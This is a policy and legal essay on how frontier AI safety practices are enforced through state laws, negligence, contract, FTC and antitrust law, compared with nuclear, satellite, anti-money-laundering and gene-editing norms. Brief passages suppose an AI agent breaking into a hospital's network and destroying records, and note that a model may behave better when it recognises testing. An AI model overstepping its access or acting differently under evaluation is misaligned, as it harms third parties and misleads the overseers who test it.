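The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A California Legislature analysis lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, which the attorney general would prove largely with the company's own documents and evidence of what it did.

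New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that became law the following March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Unlike California, New York will bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a required charge (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

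Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers had approved by mid-2026, requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS. California and New York only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. A developer can therefore refuse outside testing in those two states if it says so publicly, but not under SB 315.

Earlier opposition exempts nobody from these laws. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53 in the legislature, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The Act binds the members of all these groups on the same terms as Anthropic. Objecting did matter before the vote, because legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation that they had added to the bill in July 2025. The removal relieved every developer, not just those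 that had objected.

California's SB 53 requires each developer to write a framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains. A developer can set lenient thresholds, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws by passing its own statute, known as pre-emption, but it has not yet done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

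An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but lawsuits can put pressure on a state. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC's objection that the replacement dropped many testing requirements.

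In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The version they introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that differing state rules are especially costly for small companies.

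Trahan has since reversed the bill's effect with an outline, released on 19 November, that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If her version passes, Illinois's testing duty would presumably survive. But Trump could veto the bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

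### Negligence and the tugs without radios

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. Reasonable care means the care a sensible person would have taken in the same circumstances. It resembles the due diligence that states owe one another, except that the developer owes the duty and a judge or jury decides whether it took enough care.

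The leading American case on industry custom is The T.J. Hooper, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Four years earlier, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank with their cargo. Radio bulletins had forecast the storm, and tugs that received them took shelter, but these two had no working receivers.

The trial judge thought that nearly all coastal tugs carried radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand disagreed, because only one company supplied them and the others relied on whatever sets their crews brought. He held the tugs' owners liable anyway. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and a whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but in the end the courts decide what care requires.

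Either side can therefore cite custom as evidence, but custom does not settle the case. A developer that does what its peers do can still be negligent, and one that departs from their practice may have taken enough care in some other way. The tug owners' defence was also weaker than it may sound, because their trade had no settled practice of sailing without radios and had never considered radios and rejected them.

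Suppose a developer releases a model without outside testing, one of its agents breaks into a hospital's network and destroys records, and the hospital sues. The hospital would point out that five developers have agreed to let the US government test their models, and it would cite any safety pledges the defendant had made as evidence of reasonable practice. The developer would reply that outside testing is still patchy and that California and New York considered requiring it but decided not to. California's finding about best practice would be of only limited help to the hospital, because it concerns frameworks rather than outside tests.

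Hand later suggested a way to weigh such arguments. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), he wrote that a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the relevant probability is the amount of the reduction. In an invented example, outside testing would cost a developer $10 million, including the delay, and cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 4% to 2%. The expected saving is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, so skipping the test would be careless. But if the developer's internal tests had already cut the chance to 2.5%, the outside test would lower it by only 0.5 percentage points, saving $5 million, and skipping it would be reasonable.

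On this reasoning, the quality of a developer's own tests matters more than the number of rivals that hire outside testers. A developer that has refused outside testing for years gets no credit for refusing. Its statements refusing it may even hurt its case, because they prove that it knew about the precaution. A record of why it refused and what it did instead can help.

The hospital would also have to prove causation. In the first version of the example, the test halves the risk, so there is an even chance that it would have prevented the break-in. Courts generally require more than that, so the hospital could lose even though the developer was careless. Causation was easier for the barge owners to prove, because the tugs that heard the forecast had taken shelter.

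No American court seems to have decided yet whether the safety practices of frontier developers set the standard of care. The closest cases concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users. In November 2025, victims and their families filed seven product liability lawsuits against OpenAI over psychological harm. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, thought these might grow into a mass tort action. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI, among other things, of compressing months of safety testing into a week to beat a competitor's release. If one of these cases goes to trial, a jury may have to consider how much testing a careful developer does, though for a different kind of danger.

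### Contract terms that nobody wrote down

Businesses rarely write down everything they expect of each other, so contract law fills some of the gaps with the common practices of their trade. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all American states have adopted, defines a usage of trade as a practice observed so regularly in a trade that the parties can justifiably expect it in their own transaction. A party that relies on a usage must prove it as a fact, typically with witnesses from the trade.

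A trade usage can bind a company that dislikes it. Under the official comment on the Code, a usage may be new and need not be universal. The great majority of decent dealers must observe it, but it can still count if "dissidents ready to cut corners do not agree". Those dissidents could include an AI developer that rejects a practice most of the industry follows.

Shell had agreed to sell asphalt to Nanakuli Paving in Hawaii at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. In 1974 it raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. Suppliers to the island's pavers customarily held the old price for jobs the pavers had already bid on, and Nanakuli argued that Shell had to do the same. In 1981 a federal appeals court agreed and restored a jury's verdict for Nanakuli, even though the written price term seemed to favour Shell.

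The UN sales convention has a similar rule for sales of goods between businesses in different countries. Article 9 binds the parties to usages they have agreed to and practices they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to any usage they knew or should have known of, if businesses in that trade widely know it and regularly observe it in contracts of the same type. The United States, China and France have joined the convention, but Britain has not.

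Both sets of rules let the parties exclude a usage. A developer that sells access to a model could state in the contract that it does not promise outside testing of the model and that no usage of trade adds such a duty. Shell's experience suggests that the developer should name the practice rather than rely on a general term that only implies its exclusion.

This is the closest private law comes to the persistent objector rule, and in some ways it is more generous. The developer doesn't have to object while the usage is forming or keep repeating its objection. It can wait until the usage is well established and exclude it in the next contract. But it needs the customer's agreement each time, and a large customer may insist on the tests. The clause also doesn't affect outsiders' rights. If the customer in the earlier example is a bank and the model's agent damages a hospital, the hospital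 can still sue for negligence, because it never agreed to the clause.

For now, a customer would struggle to prove that outside testing is a trade usage, because too few developers do it regularly and their arrangements differ too much. A usage of publishing a system card with each release would be easier to prove. There is also some doubt about which rules apply, because both the convention and the Code's chapter on sales cover goods, while access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. American courts do, however, apply much the same principle to other contracts.

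### Holding a company to its public promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The FTC has long used this power to enforce privacy policies that companies adopted voluntarily. In 2011 it accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so the large penalty came only with the second case.

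A safety promise could work the same way. If a developer advertises that outsiders test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested, the evidence would be the advertisement and the release. It would be harder to show that the promise was material. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may not care who tested the model's knowledge of pathogens, though a hospital or a bank might.

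Courts already scrutinize AI companies' advertising. In November 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed customers to pursue claims that Anthropic had misled them about how much more usage its premium plans provide. Anthropic's website explained the plans elsewhere, but the judge would not dismiss the case on that basis because the explanations were too far from the main sales pages, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The case is not about safety, but it suggests that a developer takes a legal risk if it makes a bold safety claim on its front page and qualifies it only in the appendix to a framework.

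California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large frontier developers to misstate how well they comply with their own frameworks. An honest and reasonable mistake is a defence. The state does not have to show that a statement affected anyone's purchase, so it avoids the difficulty of proving materiality to consumers.

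A company can still change its policy. Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause, so it was not deceiving anyone about what it would do from then on. It would have been deceptive to abandon the commitment quietly and leave the old policy on its website.

This area of law favours a developer that openly refuses a practice over one that promises too much, because a developer that promised nothing has no promise to break. But even without a promise, the FTC can act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It has used this power against companies with careless data security. Large developers in California can also no longer stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework.

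### When agreeing on a practice breaks the law

Competitors that agree to adopt a practice may face antitrust liability, a risk that is small for a developer that adopts one by itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output.

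In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the other developers, which stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause, a court might treat it as a limit on output and rule it illegal without considering their reasons. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make a pause credible, such as verification and consequences for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

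Arguing that the pause was for safety may not help. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

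Competitors also risk a lawsuit if they try to force a holdout to comply. In the 1950s, a maker of gas burners sued, alleging that an industry association had unfairly refused its product a safety seal and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without one. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961). If the leading AI developers and cloud companies agreed to refuse computing power to any developer that lacked outside testing, the excluded developer could make a similar claim.

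A lawsuit over joint restraint is already under way. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, on behalf of paying users nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

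The case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

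The plaintiffs object to the alleged agreement among the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The companies may answer that praise for an essay from several executives is not an agreement to do anything in particular, which seems a serious problem for the plaintiffs. No court has ruled on that question. By mid-November, the judge had only refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

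Federal officials have responded coolly to the request for a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this "moat-digging" and suspected that the companies wanted regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That would be a useful precedent for sharing test methods or details of an escape, but not for agreeing on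 release dates.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One cited the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But such a letter would not stop consumers from suing, so it would not have prevented a case like Buist.

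The White House Accord probably carries less risk than a pause, because its signatories promised internal controls and outside audits but did not promise to delay any releases. The risk would grow if they began to discuss how long to hold back a model at their regular meetings on standards. A statute would avoid most of this difficulty, since developers that stop work because the law requires it are not conspiring. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

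## What keeps other norms in place without a treaty, and what AI safety norms lack

Without a statute or contract, a safety practice lasts only while the actors involved prefer to keep it. Four norms in other fields have worked this way for years. Nearly all states have stopped nuclear test explosions, no state is known to have shot down a satellite since 2021, most countries have adopted common rules against money laundering, and almost all scientists have refrained from creating babies with edited genes. No treaty in force binds the main actors to any of these norms, and all four have had holdouts.

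### Nuclear test explosions

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that it had 179 parties by the end of August 2026 but still lacked nine of the 44. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. (A 1963 treaty bans tests in the atmosphere for many of these states, but allows them to test underground.)

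States have nevertheless almost stopped testing. They have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The three holdouts faced very different consequences. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan but lifted most of them by the end of 2001, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India fuel and technology for civilian use. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first test, though these are also a response to its missile programme. None of the older nuclear powers resumed testing in response to the holdouts, which is probably why the norm survived.

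The current threat to the norm against nuclear testing comes from the United States, which last conducted an explosive test in 1992. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing. The following March, an American official told senators that there was still no decision on what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026).

The official reason for the order is that other countries are cheating. The United States claims that China secretly tested a weapon on 22 June 2020, based on a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China calls the accusation a lie. The international organisation that monitors testing found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but its network can only detect explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. A government that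 suspects smaller tests therefore cannot be proved wrong, and it may give up its own restraint because of a breach that never happened.

Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States tested nuclear weapons, other countries would too, and would use the tests to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests, far more than China, so it benefits if everyone stops. This gives it a selfish reason to follow the norm, as long as it believes other countries are following it too.

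### Shooting down satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. Five months later the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out tests of this kind. By January 2025, 37 others had made the same promise, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

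In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Most of the states that voted for the resolution have not made the pledge. Only four countries have carried out such a test, and of these, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*.

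Russia and China seem to have faced only criticism for refusing, yet neither is known to have destroyed a satellite this way since 2021. One reason may be that the tests have little value. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a country can check that such a weapon works by intercepting missiles or by simulation, and that debris endangers its own satellites as well as its rivals'. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from past tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

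The pledge's wording also does not rule out tests that destroy nothing, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted when the United States made it, and it does not stop a state from developing such missiles or using them in a war. These gaps made the pledge easier to accept, but they also make the restraint since 2021 weak evidence that the norm could stop a state from doing something it badly wanted to do.

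By 2026 American support for the pledge had become uncertain. In July the US delegate to a UN working group listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space and left the pledge out, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. The United States has not announced it is withdrawing the pledge, but Congress never made it law, so any administration can drop it.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a body of governments that the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, and its forty recommendations are not legally binding in themselves. More than 200 countries and territories have nevertheless committed to them, mostly through regional bodies linked to the FATF.

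Governments take the FATF's recommendations seriously because assessors from other countries check whether they follow them. The assessors read a country's laws, visit to interview officials and banks, and publish grades. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst cases on a "blacklist". It asks its members to have their banks examine dealings with blacklisted countries more closely, and in extreme cases to restrict those dealings.

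In June 2000 the FATF named 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Pacific island of Nauru, and it added eight more the following year. Nauru had licensed about 400 banks that existed only on paper. In December 2001 the FATF called for countermeasures against it. Nauru abolished the banks and came off the list in 2005, and by October 2006 the FATF had removed all 23 jurisdictions.

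Being on the grey list can be costly too. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 agreed steps to get off the list.

But this pressure does not affect every country equally. In October 2025 the blacklist still contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Iran and North Korea were already largely cut off from Western finance, so the FATF had little left to threaten them with. The threat is also weak against the United States, because few banks could stop doing business with it. The United States has never been on either list, and in March 2025 it stopped requiring American companies to tell the Treasury who really owns them, although the FATF wants governments to be able to find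 this out.

### Editing genes that children inherit

In 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly accepted it. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, did so anyway, using embryos he had edited to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

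Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what He was planning. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected in private. No inspector discovered the experiment, and the public learned of it that November, when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found documents about the trial online.

He Jiankui lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The norm was therefore stronger after the affair, but three children had already been born with edited genes.

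He had also taken advantage of vague wording. In his ethics application, he cited a 2017 report by the American national academies, which had concluded that trials might be permissible under strict conditions. Few experts thought he met those conditions, but no international body could have told him so beforehand.

In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. But that October, an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryos can be edited safely. Companies with investors may therefore soon test the norm, and they are harder to shame than a lone academic.

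### Seven supports

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, name three conditions that help a norm spread: important actors can accept it, others can check whether they comply, and someone can enforce it. The four cases suggest a more detailed list. In the table, "mutual restraint" means actors hold back because they expect that if they don't, others won't either.

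| Support | Nuclear tests | Shooting down satellites | Money laundering | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Yes, though not in force | Short pledges in similar words | Yes, in detail | Conference statements |
| Clear line between compliance and breach | Yes, except for very small explosions | Yes | No, assessors have to judge | Clear act, vague conditions |
| Public record of who accepts and who objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through national laws |
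| Independent detection | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Yes | Partly, through visits | No |
| Body that interprets the norm | No, the monitors only supply data | No | Yes | No common one |
| Price for holdouts | Lasting for North Korea, brief for India and Pakistan | Criticism | High for weaker states | Prison in one case |
| Mutual restraint | Yes, but under strain | Some | Little | Little |

None of the norms has all seven supports. The norms on nuclear and satellite tests work without a body to interpret them because an explosion or a cloud of debris needs little interpretation. Anyone with good enough radar can see the debris from a satellite test, and the State Department called the satellite pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

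Both norms also prohibit something, whereas the money-laundering standards require countries to do something and do it well, and nobody can tell from outside whether a bank has checked a customer properly. The FATF therefore needed detailed rules, visits, grades and sanctions. An AI safety norm that requires a developer to test its models is more like the FATF's standards than like a ban on explosions, so it probably needs many of the same measures.

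### How many of these supports frontier AI has

**AI safety norms are partly set out in agreed texts.** Developers and governments have the Seoul pledge, the EU's Code of Practice, the White House Accord and the laws of a few American states. These texts overlap most on publishing a safety framework, but no single text on testing covers all the leading developers.

**AI safety norms define which models need scrutiny more clearly than they define what developers must do.** Governments are starting to use similar amounts of computing power to decide which models need special scrutiny. According to GCSP, South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point near California's figure of 10^26 operations, though the EU's is lower. These figures will need revising as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. It is much less clear what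 counts as an adequate test, so a developer could run a few easy tests and truthfully say that it had tested its model.

**Public records of who accepts AI safety norms mostly cover companies.** Anyone can look up who signed the main pledges and how the Future of Life Institute grades developers, though these records do not reliably show why a company stayed out. For states, AI safety has no equivalent of the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), which tracks the countries that have pledged not to test anti-satellite missiles. To find out which governments accept a duty to have models tested, a reader has to piece together speeches and votes.

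**Independent detection of violations is mostly missing.** Outsiders can tell when a company hasn't published a framework or system card, but they can rarely tell whether it ran the tests it described or what its models do before release.

**Only some places have a body that interprets AI safety norms.** The EU's AI Office can tell a developer whether its measures satisfy the AI Act, subject to review by the courts. The companies that signed the White House Accord meet to work out standards that they themselves would have to follow. No common body could tell both Meta and Z.ai whether the same internal test can adequately replace an outside one.

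The EU can fine developers and a few American states can penalise them, but only for breaking a law. Refusing a voluntary practice may damage a developer's reputation, and governments face almost no consequences for refusing to require testing.

The FATF shows how governments could strengthen the consequences of opting out without a treaty. When it lists a country, banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with that country because their own governments tell them to be. Governments could similarly tell cloud companies to ask more questions of developers that lack outside testing. Acting on a government instruction, the cloud companies would face less antitrust risk than if they agreed among themselves to shut out a developer. But this approach would work badly against a developer that owns its data centres, or one whose home government the others cannot risk offending.

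**Mutual restraint is weak.** Leading developers have retreated from their pledges to pause, and states have no shared pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, and the United States stopped while China secretly continued at the same pace, the lead would be gone in about seven months. The United States would want to detect cheating well before then, but it currently has no reliable way to do so.

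### Why it is hard to see inside a developer

Space weapons that have not yet been used pose a similar problem. An expert told the Los Angeles Times that it is fairly easy to establish that a satellite exists and where it is, but not what it can do or what it is for (*There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing*, 2026). A satellite with a robotic arm can tow away a dead satellite or disable a working one. Outsiders can likewise find a large data centre in satellite images and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot see whether its chips are training a new model, running dangerous tests or answering customers' questions.

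Breaking a testing norm also leaves no trace. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but outsiders can't tell whether an AI developer skipped a test or ran it and withheld the results. If a developer publishes results, outsiders still have to trust that it tested the version it released, ran the tests properly and left out nothing important. A model may also behave better if it recognises that someone is testing it, which can mislead the developer too.

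A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help build the next model. A norm of testing before release does not cover that period, though some of the greatest dangers could arise then. California officials know about this internal use mainly from summaries the developers write.

Sometimes the effects reach outsiders anyway. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim may notice and investigate, but it won't necessarily discover the carelessness that led to the accident. Developers can miss such accidents too. Anthropic found three of its cases only when it reviewed old test runs.

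Staff are often the only people who could report a skipped safety test. He Jiankui's case suggests that people who know about a breach may object privately and tell nobody else, particularly if they work in the same field. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but employees still have to recognise the danger and be willing to risk their careers.

Inspectors might be able to check a developer's work without learning its secrets. Sweijs and Romansky point to a project in which Norway and Britain practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, and they think a mix of technical and social measures could overcome some of the secrecy around military AI. An inspector might watch a frontier developer's tests on its premises and publish only whether the developer ran them as promised. The auditors required by the White House Accord could take on a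 similar role if they examine the models as well as the company's internal controls.

### The case for loose norms

Defenders of soft law argue that it adapts quickly and can lead to binding rules. Both arguments matter for AI, because a treaty written for today's models might be out of date before enough states ratified it.

Two of the four cases support the first argument. The FATF issued eight recommendations on terrorist financing within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Eight months after one country announced the anti-satellite pledge, a resolution on it received 155 votes, while broader UN talks on weapons in space have been deadlocked for decades, as Raju (2026) explains in *Space security governance*.

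However, a government can loosen an informal norm as quickly as it can tighten one. The American pledge was made in a 2022 speech and could be withdrawn in another. Treaties can also be quick. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later, though GCSP cites nuclear power as an industry that adopted rapid incident reporting without waiting for a treaty. Quick agreement seems to depend more on whether governments are frightened than on the legal form.

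Norms have a more mixed record of leading to binding rules. Most countries have written the FATF's recommendations into their own laws, and China has written the norm against gene-edited babies into its criminal law. American and Soviet moratoriums on nuclear testing in the early 1990s helped make a test-ban treaty possible, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years after the General Assembly adopted it.

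The anti-satellite pledge has not become binding even in the country that started it. Lowy Institute found that two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed in Congress and that nobody later introduced a bill to make the pledge law. Congress had gone further in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not conduct such tests. In October 2025, the United States told the UN that states should move beyond a "narrow focus" on legally binding measures against weapons in space (United States, 2025).

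Loose norms therefore seem better at laying the groundwork for national laws than for treaties. California, New York and the EU also built their AI rules partly on what developers were already doing. Loose norms work less well where a practice needs the agreement of rival states, which is where a norm on frontier AI would be most useful.

A loose norm could also replace a stricter rule. Sweijs and Romansky report the view that new norms on military AI would distract from the law that already applies to it. The same could happen with frontier AI if governments treated a voluntary testing scheme as the whole of their duty to prevent harm to other countries. Some states also profess a norm for the sake of their reputation without changing what they do, which researchers call "norm signalling". An informal norm makes this easy, though the FATF has shown that outside assessors can make it harder.

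### Leaving a treaty and letting a norm lapse

A state that wants to leave a treaty usually has to announce it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave on the terms the treaty sets or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no terms for leaving, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

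Arms-control treaties often require a withdrawing state to explain itself too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both allow a state to leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give notice and describe those events. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Russia disagreed, but it had six months to prepare and a stated reason to dispute.

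These rules can still leave room for dispute. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but suspended it one day before the three months' notice expired. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Even so, everyone knew the date North Korea stopped considering itself bound.

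It is unclear whether the United States still intends to keep its pledge on satellites, has quietly dropped it, or has not decided. Other states cannot protest against a withdrawal that has not been announced, and they might learn of it only after the United States destroys another satellite.

An AI safety practice can weaken even less visibly, because a developer can keep publishing a system card while cutting back the tests behind it. California's rule on publishing changes to a framework requires the developer to give the public a reason, as a treaty would, but after the change rather than before it. The rule also covers only what the developer put in its framework.

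Governments that wanted a firmer commitment could add a notice period for withdrawal to a voluntary pledge. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months for a treaty limiting the computing power used to train models, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Most of the 86 international agreements it compares with the proposal have longer notice periods. Four months would let the remaining members start building before a rival outside the agreement could pull ahead.

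A notice period for outside testing could be shorter because, although a developer can stop testing overnight, its competitors need only enough time to decide whether to continue theirs. A state's promise to give notice would not be legally binding if the state meant it only politically, but it would give other governments and developers a definite date and a stated reason to respond to. A state or company that broke the promise would also find it harder to pretend nothing had changed.
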